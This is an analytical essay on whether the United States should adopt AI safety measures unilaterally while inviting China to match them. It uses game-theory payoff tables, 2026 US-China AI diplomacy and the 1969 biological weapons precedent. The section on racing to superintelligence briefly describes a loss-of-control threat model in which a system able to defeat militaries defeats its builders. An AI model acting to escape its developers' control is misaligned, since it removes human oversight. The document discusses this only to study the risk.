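# Reciprocal unilateral policy and US-China AI agreements: the "even if China cheats" argument

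## What does the "even if China cheats" argument say?

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI, and each government sees the technology as central to their rivalry. Many people who work on AI policy want the two governments to agree on safety rules or limits, since an accident or a misused model in one country could cause harm in the other. A recurring objection is that China would cheat by signing an agreement, secretly breaking the rules, and pulling ahead while the United States complied.

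The "even if China cheats" argument responds to the objection that China might cheat on an AI agreement. The argument accepts this objection and proposes that the United States use reciprocal unilateral measures, which are steps a state takes by its own decision, without a binding treaty, while inviting a rival to match them. The United States should pick only measures that it would want for its own sake. If China then cheats, the United States loses the extra safety that a matching Chinese step would have brought, but it still has a policy that it wanted anyway.

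### The premises

The "even if China cheats" argument can be made for a hypothetical US rule requiring developers to test every new frontier model, before release, for the ability to help someone design a novel pathogen.

1. The rule leaves the United States better off than having no rule, even if China has none.
2. If China adopted a matching rule, the United States would be better off still.
3. Inviting China to adopt one costs little, and the United States does not make its own rule depend on the answer.
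4. So the United States should adopt the rule and send the invitation. If China cheats, the United States loses the gain in premise 2 and keeps the gain in premise 1.

Most of the work happens in premise 1, which is a claim about the policy and hardly about China at all. Someone has to argue it afresh for each measure. For the pathogen test it is plausible: a terrorist could misuse an American model whatever Chinese laboratories do, and the cost is some delay before release. For a rule that stopped all frontier training for a year it is much harder to believe, because China could use the year. Premise 1 is also modest. The United States might want a two-week testing period on its own account and a six-month one only if China had the same, and in that case the argument supports two weeks. (How to work out which policies pass is a question about payoffs, and the next section takes it up.)

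Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes the best case for premise 2 in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He argues that safer Chinese systems make a cross-border catastrophe less likely, and that knowing what precautions the other country takes can calm a race in which each side assumes the worst. He imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Some good policies fail premise 2. A rule that protects American teenagers from American chatbots may be worth having, but the United States would gain almost nothing if China copied it, so there is no point in making it a subject of diplomacy.

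Premise 3 needs more care than it usually gets, even though it looks harmless. Inviting China to match a testing rule tends to involve explaining the tests, and Sheehan concedes that the line between working out how to test for a dangerous capability and working out how to build it can be fine. A second risk arises only if China accepts, because officials may then start to rely on its promise.

### How a treaty differs

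In an ordinary arms-control bargain, each side accepts an unwanted limit because the other side does too. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and the United States would never have wanted such a cap without China's. The deal would then benefit the United States only by limiting China, so if China secretly exceeded the cap, the United States would be worse off than if it had signed nothing.

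The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", makes this point, arguing that an agreement constrains the party that honours it and gives an advantage to the party that defects. The institute adds that AI has no counterpart to naval tonnage, which diplomats once used to limit fleets. An inspector would learn little about a model's capability by counting its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and a research programme that obeyed a treaty would look the same as one that broke it. If that is right, a training cap is about the worst thing to put in a treaty, because its value depends on compliance that nobody can check.

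The "even if China cheats" argument is consistent with all of this. Premise 1 does not require Washington to know what China is doing, though other parts of the approach need some verification, as a later section explains.

The argument excludes any measure that the United States would accept only in exchange for something. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), quotes the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, who wants the talks to aim at agreements with "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". A government normally wants a constraint on its own capabilities only if its rival bears one too, so McGuire's goal falls outside the argument unless someone shows that the United States would gain from the constraint by itself. The Council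 on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* similarly warns against treating the 2024 statement that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons as a template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development. That warning seems correct, because a promise that demanded little and that both governments were happy to make tells us little about whether they would make a demanding one.

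### Three failures that "cheating" blurs

When people say that China would cheat, they may have any of three events in mind, and the damage differs.

China may openly decline to reciprocate. Strictly speaking, this is not cheating, since China has promised nothing. The United States does not receive the extra gain and knows it will not, but the argument still holds because premise 1 assumes this situation. At most, an open refusal would embarrass politicians who presented the policy at home as the first half of a deal.

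China cheats in the proper sense if it promises to match the policy and secretly defects. The argument still holds in this case, provided that the United States did nothing because of the promise that it would not have done anyway. But Washington might have relied on China's word to extend the testing period from two weeks to six months, move intelligence analysts off Chinese laboratories, or spend less on defending its networks because it assumed that Chinese models had passed their tests. Each of those choices makes sense only if China complies. If China defects, the United States loses more than the extra gain that compliance would have brought, and because the defection is secret, the loss keeps growing until somebody notices. So the claim that cheating does not make the policy a mistake holds only while the policy is unconditional, meaning that a state keeps it in the same form whatever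 its rival does. The policy can become conditional, meaning that the state adopts or keeps it only while the rival does its part, without anybody deciding on the change.

China may also comply for a while and then stop. The United States then gets the extra gain for as long as China complies. If China stops openly, the United States is in the same position as if China had openly refused from the start, with the same reasons for keeping its own rule, except that it cannot take back any testing methods it has shared. If China stops quietly, the case becomes one of secret defection.

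Lapses of this kind can happen without bad faith, and not only on China's side. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. A Chinese official could apply the same four premises to the United States and cite the end of that channel as a recent example.

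### "AI safety in parallel" and its relatives

Sheehan calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country keeps developing AI and also acts to reduce its risks, because it believes its own security requires this "regardless of what the other does". He thinks binding, enforceable agreements probably cannot be achieved for now, and he treats them as a bonus.

The scheme does not rely on trust, so American officials should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk very seriously. But in Sheehan's experience, technical conversations often show whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem. He treats that, along with a cold assessment of the other side's interests, as evidence of what it will do. He would also reject an offer of Chinese safety measures in return for looser US controls on chip exports, because he thinks a government that adopts safety measures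 as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly.

This fits premises 1 and 2 closely, but it fits less well with the picture of America going first and China deciding whether to follow. Sheehan reports that over four years China has introduced the most extensive AI regulations in the world, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. On rules like these, the United States would be matching China. He does not want Washington to copy them, since many conflict with American ideas of free speech and of the state's power over companies, but he thinks it could learn from China's technical and regulatory tools. To him, it matters far more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things. He admits that all this might not be enough, depending on where the technology goes.

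The "parallel" idea was already circulating by mid-July, when MacCarthy and Schonander credited it to Sheehan nine days before Carnegie published his essay. They distinguish conditional from unconditional policy more sharply than he does. Their framework rules out testing, safety protocols or restraint that one side adopts only because the other agrees to do the same. In their reading, the governments negotiated when and where to announce the 2024 nuclear statement, but neither made its adherence depend on the other's. They also ask for less than the argument allows, since they do not want the talks to aim even for shared norms, whereas a reciprocal unilateral measure includes an explicit request that the rival do the same.

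That request appears in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, which MacCarthy wrote alone. He suggests that China might be encouraged to adopt a safety regime similar to an American one, or to rely on the US system, without expecting an agreement at the first stage.

Some Chinese scholars would object to the piggy-backing. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that Chinese specialists published around the May summit. One of them, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, favours reciprocal exchange on incident reporting and on methods of evaluating models, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines by itself. These are scholars' opinions, not government policy, but if officials share Cai's view, the wording of the invitation matters. China might refuse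 to adopt the American rule but agree to adopt a Chinese rule against the same danger, which is all that premise 2 requires.

### What the two governments did in 2026

Official talks on AI risk had been frozen for two years when the subject came up again in the spring. MacCarthy and Schonander date this change to April 7, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and said it would not release the model publicly.

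President Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Neither the Xinhua report nor the White House fact sheet records a signed AI safety pact.

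Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks. They were delayed, and by July the first meeting was planned for shortly before Xi's autumn visit to the United States, according to a Reuters report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. On September 20, economic officials from the two sides discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).

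After Xi's visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence"), with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for either government to contact the other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two items under the older name. Neither item limits what anyone may build. Before the summit, Trump had said that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

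Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on November 11. Sheehan and the Brookings authors had asked for something close to this. The two countries also continued to compete. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.

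Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Trump told leaders the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

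It is hard to say what would count as cheating on that understanding. The Czech article Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control in general but no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. If China later let software launch a major operation, Washington could say China had broken a promise, and Beijing could deny having made one. Premise 1 is easier to judge because it is about whether the United States wants a human in its own military decisions whatever China does. Bessent seemed to think it does, since he said the rule had nothing to do with competition.

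He had also said before the trip that the two sides would advance the new dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Reuters account of his interview afterwards describes what the presidents agreed but mentions no separate session of the dialogue. As of December 2, Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time on December 14 and 15, at the G20 summit near Miami, with AI regulation among the expected topics, according to the German-language article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

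## When is a policy better for a country whatever its rival does?

An AI policy that the United States proposes to China has four possible outcomes: both countries adopt it, only the United States does, only China does, or neither does. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this is a two-by-two game. An analyst scores each outcome by how good it is for the United States, then checks which American choice scores higher for each choice China might make.

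The payoffs in this section are all illustrative, since nobody has measured what a testing rule or a pause is worth to a country. Readers who disagree with a number can replace it and see whether the result changes. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Policy | Both adopt | Only the US adopts | Only China adopts | Neither adopts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and securing models | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
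| A deep pause in frontier training | 10 | −5 | 7 | 0 |
| Restraint in a pure race | 6 | −5 | 9 | 0 |

If China adopts the policy, the United States chooses between "both" and "only China". If China does not, the United States chooses between "only the US" and "neither".

### Testing and securing models: harmony

Suppose the United States requires its developers to test models for dangerous abilities and protect the model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy). If China does the same, the United States gets a payoff of 10 with the rule and 5 without it. If China does nothing, the United States gets 6 with the rule and 1 without it. Adopting the rule is 5 points better either way, so game theorists call it the dominant choice, and the decision doesn't depend on how likely China is to cheat.

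I built the row by addition. The United States starts at 1, gains 5 from its own precautions and gains 4 from China's. If China cheats, the United States loses those 4 points and ends with 6. Premise 1 of the "even if China cheats" argument is that 6 is better than 1, and premise 2 is that 10 is better than 6. Neither premise covers the comparison of 10 (both countries take precautions) with 5 (only China does). A country might want a burdensome safeguard when its rival has none, but skip it when the rival's safeguard already provides most of the benefit.

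If China's payoffs look similar, the game is called harmony. Each country does what suits it best, and the other gains.

### A deep pause: the stag hunt

Now suppose the policy is to stop training more capable models for a year. If both countries stop, researchers get a year to work on safety and nobody falls behind, which is worth 10 to the United States. If only the United States stops, China moves ahead and the United States gets −5. If only China stops, the United States gains a lead but continues dangerous work, which is worth 7.

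The United States would pause if it knew China would (10 beats 7) and would carry on if it knew China would not (0 beats −5). So it needs to estimate the probability *p* that China complies.

- Pausing is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is 15*p* − 5.
- Carrying on is worth 7*p* + 0(1 − *p*), which is 7*p*.

Pausing is at least as good when 15*p* − 5 ≥ 7*p*, or *p* ≥ 5/8. The United States should pause only if it thinks the chance of Chinese compliance is at least 62.5 percent.

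The 5 in that fraction is what the United States loses by pausing when China does not. The 8 is that 5 plus the 3 points it loses by carrying on when China pauses. Anything that makes a Chinese breach less harmful to the United States lowers the threshold. If the United States could detect the breach early and resume work, losing 1 point instead of 5, the threshold would fall to a 25 percent chance of compliance.

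This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, relies on the same logic, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust.

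In a stag hunt, neither player gains by cheating a partner who keeps the deal. If China had the same payoffs as the United States here, it would break a pause only because it expected the United States to break it. People who say that China would cheat no matter what are assuming that China has different payoffs, in which case the game is not a stag hunt.

### A pure race: the prisoner's dilemma

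In that game, each country values being ahead more than any safety it could get from mutual restraint. If China holds back, the United States gets 9 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 0 by racing and −5 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States in both cases. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the calculation used for the pause now gives 11*p* − 5 ≥ 9*p*, so *p* would have to be at least 2.5, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Yet if both countries race, each gets 0, when each could have had 6 if both had held back.

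This is the prisoner's dilemma, named for a story about two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The R Street Institute's warning against signing anything fits this row best. The warning also partly fits the pause, because a lone complier suffers there too, but in the pause the defector would have done better by complying.

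Enforcement can help here, but the "even if China cheats" argument cannot, because the United States does not want the policy for its own sake. Suppose a country that races while the other holds back suffers a penalty of more than 3. Its payoff then falls below 6, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If the penalty is more than 5 and applies whatever the rival does, holding back becomes dominant. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a similar attempt to change China's payoffs. Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse any pacing deal (a deal to slow the improvement of frontier AI) that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one.

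Which row a policy belongs in is not always obvious. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, whereas the table above classifies adopting safe practices as harmony. Both classifications could be right, for different rules. If a rule required a test so slow that American companies lost their customers to untested Chinese models, the 6 in the top row might drop to 0. The United States would then want the rule only if it saw at least a one-in-six chance that China would adopt it too.

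### Choosing the strength

So far each policy has been all or nothing, but a government can usually choose how much of it to have.

Let *s* be the strength of US restraint, with 0 meaning none. Suppose the United States loses *s*² by restraining itself, so each step adds a larger loss than the one before (1 for the first step, 3 for the second, 5 for the third). Suppose it also gains 2*s* in safety if China does nothing and 6*s* if China matches its restraint. The net value of restraint is then 2*s* − *s*² if China does nothing and 6*s* − *s*² if China matches it.

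| Strength *s* | Worth if China matches it | Worth if China does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | −3 |

Algebra shows that these rows include the best choices. The formula for acting alone, 2*s* − *s*², equals 1 − (*s* − 1)², which peaks at 1 when *s* = 1. The United States would therefore choose strength 1 if it knew China would do nothing. Any strength between 0 and 2 is better than doing nothing, even if the United States acts alone, and strength 2 breaks even. The formula for a policy that China matches, 6*s* − *s*², equals 9 − (*s* − 3)², which peaks at 9 when *s* = 3, but a policy of that strength loses 3 points if China cheats.

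At strength 2, the United States gets 8 of the possible 9 points if China matches the policy. If China cheats, the United States ends up no worse off than with no policy, but 1 point worse off than at strength 1. Moving from strength 1 to strength 2 therefore risks 1 point for a chance to gain 3 (8 instead of 5), which is worthwhile on average if China is more than 25 percent likely to comply.

More generally, if China matches with probability *p*, restraint of strength *s* is worth (2 + 4*p*)*s* − *s*² on average, and the best strength is 1 + 2*p*. The United States would choose 1 if it expected China not to match, 2 if it thought the odds were even, and 3 only if it were certain that China would match.

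With these numbers, the "even if China cheats" argument supports a policy of any strength up to 2, but not 3. I suspect that some disputes about slowing AI down come from overlooking how the argument depends on the policy's strength. If one person calls a slowdown sensible whatever China does and another calls it reckless without Chinese compliance, both may be right, because the first may be thinking of a month's delay and the second of a year's.

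The formulas do not show what happens if China keeps to strength 3 while the United States quietly slips back to 1. That depends on where the extra 4*s* comes from. If each step of Chinese restraint makes Americans safer whatever America does, for example by keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists, slipping back gives the United States 13 points instead of 9. Every step above strength 1 is then a prisoner's dilemma, and China has good reason to worry about American cheating. If a step helps only when both countries take it, as when a pause gains time only while nobody is training, slipping back gives 5 points instead of 9, and neither country is tempted to cheat.

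### Why ask China at all?

An agreement can still add value when a policy is worth having anyway. In the testing row, 4 of the 10 points depend on China, so an invitation that raises the chance of Chinese adoption by 25 percentage points is worth 1 point on average. But if testing is dominant for China too, China may adopt it without an invitation, and then the invitation adds nothing. The larger gain comes from both countries adopting a stronger policy. They get 5 points each if each does only what is best alone, and 8 each if they are confident enough in each other to go to strength 2.

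In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wanted the United States to build nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and punish the attacker, but that were not much good for striking first and did not need to react quickly. "This may not be a bad policy to follow unilaterally," he wrote, but it has a greater advantage if the enemy follows it too, because each side designs its forces partly in answer to the other's. If Moscow thought American missiles were meant for a sudden attack, it would be tempted to build a quick-reacting force of its own, which would put Americans in more danger. He concluded that the policy was "to some extent" conditional, since the motive for it grows if the enemy reciprocates.

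Schelling called the process "reciprocal unilateral action". Thirty years later, researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) studied "reciprocal unilateral measures" as a replacement for treaties. This report takes its term from their study.

None of this required the two sides to trust each other. Schelling even thought that pretending to trust each other would get in the way, because it would stop people from thinking clearly about the interests they shared. He also thought that unspoken limits work best when they are obvious, such as a complete ban or a line on a map, because a rival can recognise them without a negotiation. Strength 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 is not obvious in this way, so a government that wanted China to match a moderate measure would have to say plainly what the measure was and what it was for.

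He also warned that the value of a measure can change quickly. A satellite that gives warning of an attack one year may help an attacker choose targets the next. If the same is true of AI, a policy that was worth adopting unilaterally may not stay that way, so someone has to keep checking.

One of his examples is a conditional policy, like strength 3, so it falls outside the "even if China cheats" argument. When he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing an agreement. He counted this as real arms control, and he judged that each would probably start testing again if the other did. He admitted that without inspections the United States could not be sure the Soviets were not testing.

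In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin generalized this thinking by defining arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its scope and violence, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. That definition requires neither a treaty nor a cut in weapons.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguishes harmony from cooperation. In harmony, governments pursue their own interests without regard for others, and the results happen to help the others. In cooperation, governments adjust what they do to what others want or are likely to want. Strength 1 on both sides is harmony, while Strength 2 is cooperation because the United States goes beyond what it would choose alone in the hope that China will too. Keohane adds that the adjustment need not involve bargaining, so reciprocal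 unilateral measures can count as cooperation under his definition.

The "safety in parallel" that Matt Sheehan describes in his Carnegie Endowment essay is mostly harmony. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is too, at least as MacCarthy and Schonander read it. Keohane holds that cooperation is unnecessary where harmony exists, which helps explain why such statements are easy to agree on and change so little.

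He also thinks harmony is rare, even where everyone stands to gain. Countries benefit overall from open trade, but their governments protect the industries that would bear the costs of adjustment. A testing rule could face the same problem, with the country gaining but the developers who bear the delay lobbying against it. One of their better arguments is that the rule helps their Chinese competitors, and that argument would be much weaker if China adopted a matching rule. So a Chinese promise might help the United States adopt a policy that was already in its own interest.

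I would be more cautious above strength 2. Keohane cites studies of crises and game experiments in which combining threats and punishments with promises and rewards produced more cooperation than persuasion and good example did. That is a reason to doubt that example alone would bring China to a strength where it would be strongly tempted to cheat.

### Does a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

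The hardest policy to place in the table is restraint in building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AI with general human-level abilities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to go beyond human-level AI and build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose.

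Supporters of a race believe that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which must include the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also believe that states know this, act rationally and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions, without defending them, to show that they make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

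One risk of racing is war. If China believed that an American project would soon destroy its deterrent, it would have a reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. China would have no such reason if it did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States could try to hide the project, but China could watch the construction and the energy use. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety. Espionage would not solve the problem, because China would keep pace if it could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if it could not.

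Another is loss of control. A system that can defeat the world's militaries can also defeat the people who built it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely losing control is, but they argue that the race makes it more likely. The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and improvement that fast leaves little time to work out how to control it.

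The third danger would remain even if the United States won the race and kept control. A few people in a company or a government agency would hold power that no court or legislature could check, and this could end American democracy, which some people want to protect by racing.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint to victory, and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back better whatever the rival did. That contradicts their text, so I have swapped them back.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10*p* and that of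 racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better if *p* is greater than one in nine.

The threshold is so low because of two assumptions about payoffs. The first is that winning alone is far worse than mutual restraint (2 against 10), which the three dangers all support. The second is that losing is hardly worse than a race between both countries (0 against 1). I find the second harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which treats being at an adversary's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to a state. It would hold if a two-sided race nearly always ended in disaster, but not if the United States had a good chance of winning the race safely.

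In an example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman agree that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead, since 10 percent is less than 20. To hold back, it would need to be 90 percent confident that China will too, and it is only 80 percent confident. According to their table, about 11 percent confidence would be enough.

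The 90 percent comes from comparing the United States' chances of survival under each choice. If building it ends in disaster with probability *d*, the United States survives with probability 1 − *d*. If the United States holds back, it survives with probability *p*, the chance that China holds back too. So it should hold back only if *p* is at least 1 − *d*. If the danger of war, added to the danger of losing control, raised *d* to 60 percent, the United States would need only 40 percent confidence that China would hold back.

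This also weakens the paper's claim about verification. Katzke and Futerman say that the confidence a country needs falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so checks on China could be "far from perfect". That is true only if the payoffs for winning alone and losing alone stay fixed. If 100 is added to both of the deep pause's outcomes in which China complies, the gap grows from 10 to 110 but the threshold is still 5/8. A low threshold also requires winning to be bad.

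Readers with different beliefs might fill in the table for holding back from superintelligence as follows. Only the top row comes from the paper.

| Reader | Both hold back | Only the US holds back | Only China holds back | Neither holds back | When the US should hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Chance of Chinese restraint at least 1/9 |
| Fears loss of control, but fears a Chinese decisive advantage more | 10 | −20 | 2 | 1 | Chance at least 21/29, about 72 percent |
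| Expects a decisive advantage and doubts loss of control | 6 | −5 | 9 | 0 | Never without enforcement |
| Expects to lose control of any superintelligence, whoever builds it | 10 | −9 | −9 | −10 | Always |

A reader who most fears a decisive Chinese advantage still sees a stag hunt, but wants strong evidence that China will hold back before the United States does. Doubting that developers would lose control of the AI makes a bigger difference, because winning then becomes a prize and the situation is a pure race again. A reader with those doubts also has to believe that the United States could finish the project without provoking an attack and remain a democracy afterwards, since both dangers exist even if the AI stays under control.

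Someone who thinks AI's risks are small and its benefits large may not want mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs like this. Leaving out the risk of catastrophe, two players who always develop AI unsafely expect 68 points each over the whole race, and two who always develop it safely expect 59. Game theorists call such a game deadlock, and its players have no reason to agree to restraint. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Once that risk passes about 13 percent (1 − 59/68), the players would do better if both stayed safe, even though unsafe play still earns more points in every round.

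For the reader in the bottom row, restraint satisfies premise 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) explores this possibility with a model in which the harms of winning can exceed the benefits, and works out how large the harms must be before holding back is in a state's own interest. But holding back alone only improves the outcome in that row from −10 to −9, because China builds the system anyway and the disaster comes a little later. Nearly all of the policy's value therefore depends on getting China to hold back too.

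A reader can also doubt that winning the race would give a country a decisive advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will copy whatever the leader builds, and points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If so, winning or losing matters less to a country, which weakens the case for racing and much of the case for a special treaty to prevent the race. Katzke and Futerman would accept much of this. They say that gradual progress would probably not give any state a decisive advantage, and that the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence.

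## What happened when the United States gave up biological and chemical weapons before its rivals did?

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning these weapons but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This makes the case one of the most severe tests of the "even if China cheats" argument. Analysing it also doesn't require inventing payoffs, because Nixon's advisers wrote down what they thought the weapons were worth.

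### The 1969 review

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified memos behind the decision. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of chemical and biological weapons to grow. The Vietnam War had already made the public hostile to these weapons, and Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was sending the White House studies that described biological weapons as risky and of little use.

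By October the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, had summarised the findings. Biological agents were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. Because disease takes time to appear, the United States might not notice an attack or know who was behind it, and retaliating with germs would take effect too late to matter. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

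The four options ranged from keeping every kind of biological weapon to doing only defensive research. Keeping them all would have meant expanding the programme, which the staff called politically unacceptable. The stocks also decayed, and replacing the wheat rust (a crop disease) alone cost $800,000 a year. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, supported doing only defensive research.

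None of this assumed that the Soviets would disarm. The staff thought a Soviet germ attack alongside a nuclear one was "credible but tenuous", and admitted that a secret attack could kill a large part of the American population. An American biological arsenal would not have helped in either case, but public health measures and better warning devices might have. This is premise 1 of the "even if China cheats" argument, applied to a real weapon by people who had access to the intelligence.

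Nixon's decision also closely followed the rest of the argument. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he supports a British draft treaty, hopes that the American example will help the cause of peace, and promises that the new limits will not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy" who ignores them. The secret order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to keep watching other countries' programmes and let American scientists study offensive uses of germs where they needed to know what to defend against.

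Washington may also have wanted to discourage other countries from developing biological weapons, a motive it could not easily announce. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap way for hostile countries to offset American nuclear forces. On this account, Nixon was trying to persuade other governments that the weapons were not worth the effort, and the message was misleading because secret American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale.

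The two accounts are compatible. A weapon that can kill millions may be of little use to a country with thousands of nuclear warheads but very useful to a country with none. The United States therefore gave up something it hardly needed and stood to gain a lot if others did the same, which made this close to an ideal case for a reciprocal unilateral measure.

### A treaty without inspections

Britain wanted a treaty that covered biological weapons but not chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it changed its position, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a paper he submitted to Congress. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it took effect on March 26, 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A government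 that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The treaty asked very little of the United States that Nixon had not already ordered. (One American agency disobeyed him. As Wampler recounts, Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.)

Leitenberg writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviets had worked on these weapons since about 1928, using microbes found in nature. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) calls the work that followed the expansion a second generation, in which scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make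 germs better suited to war. Much of this work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. According to the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, its secret task was to create disease strains that had never existed in nature.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and three ministries, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were on standby to start making germs if a major war seemed near, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year. By 1990 the Soviets had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000.

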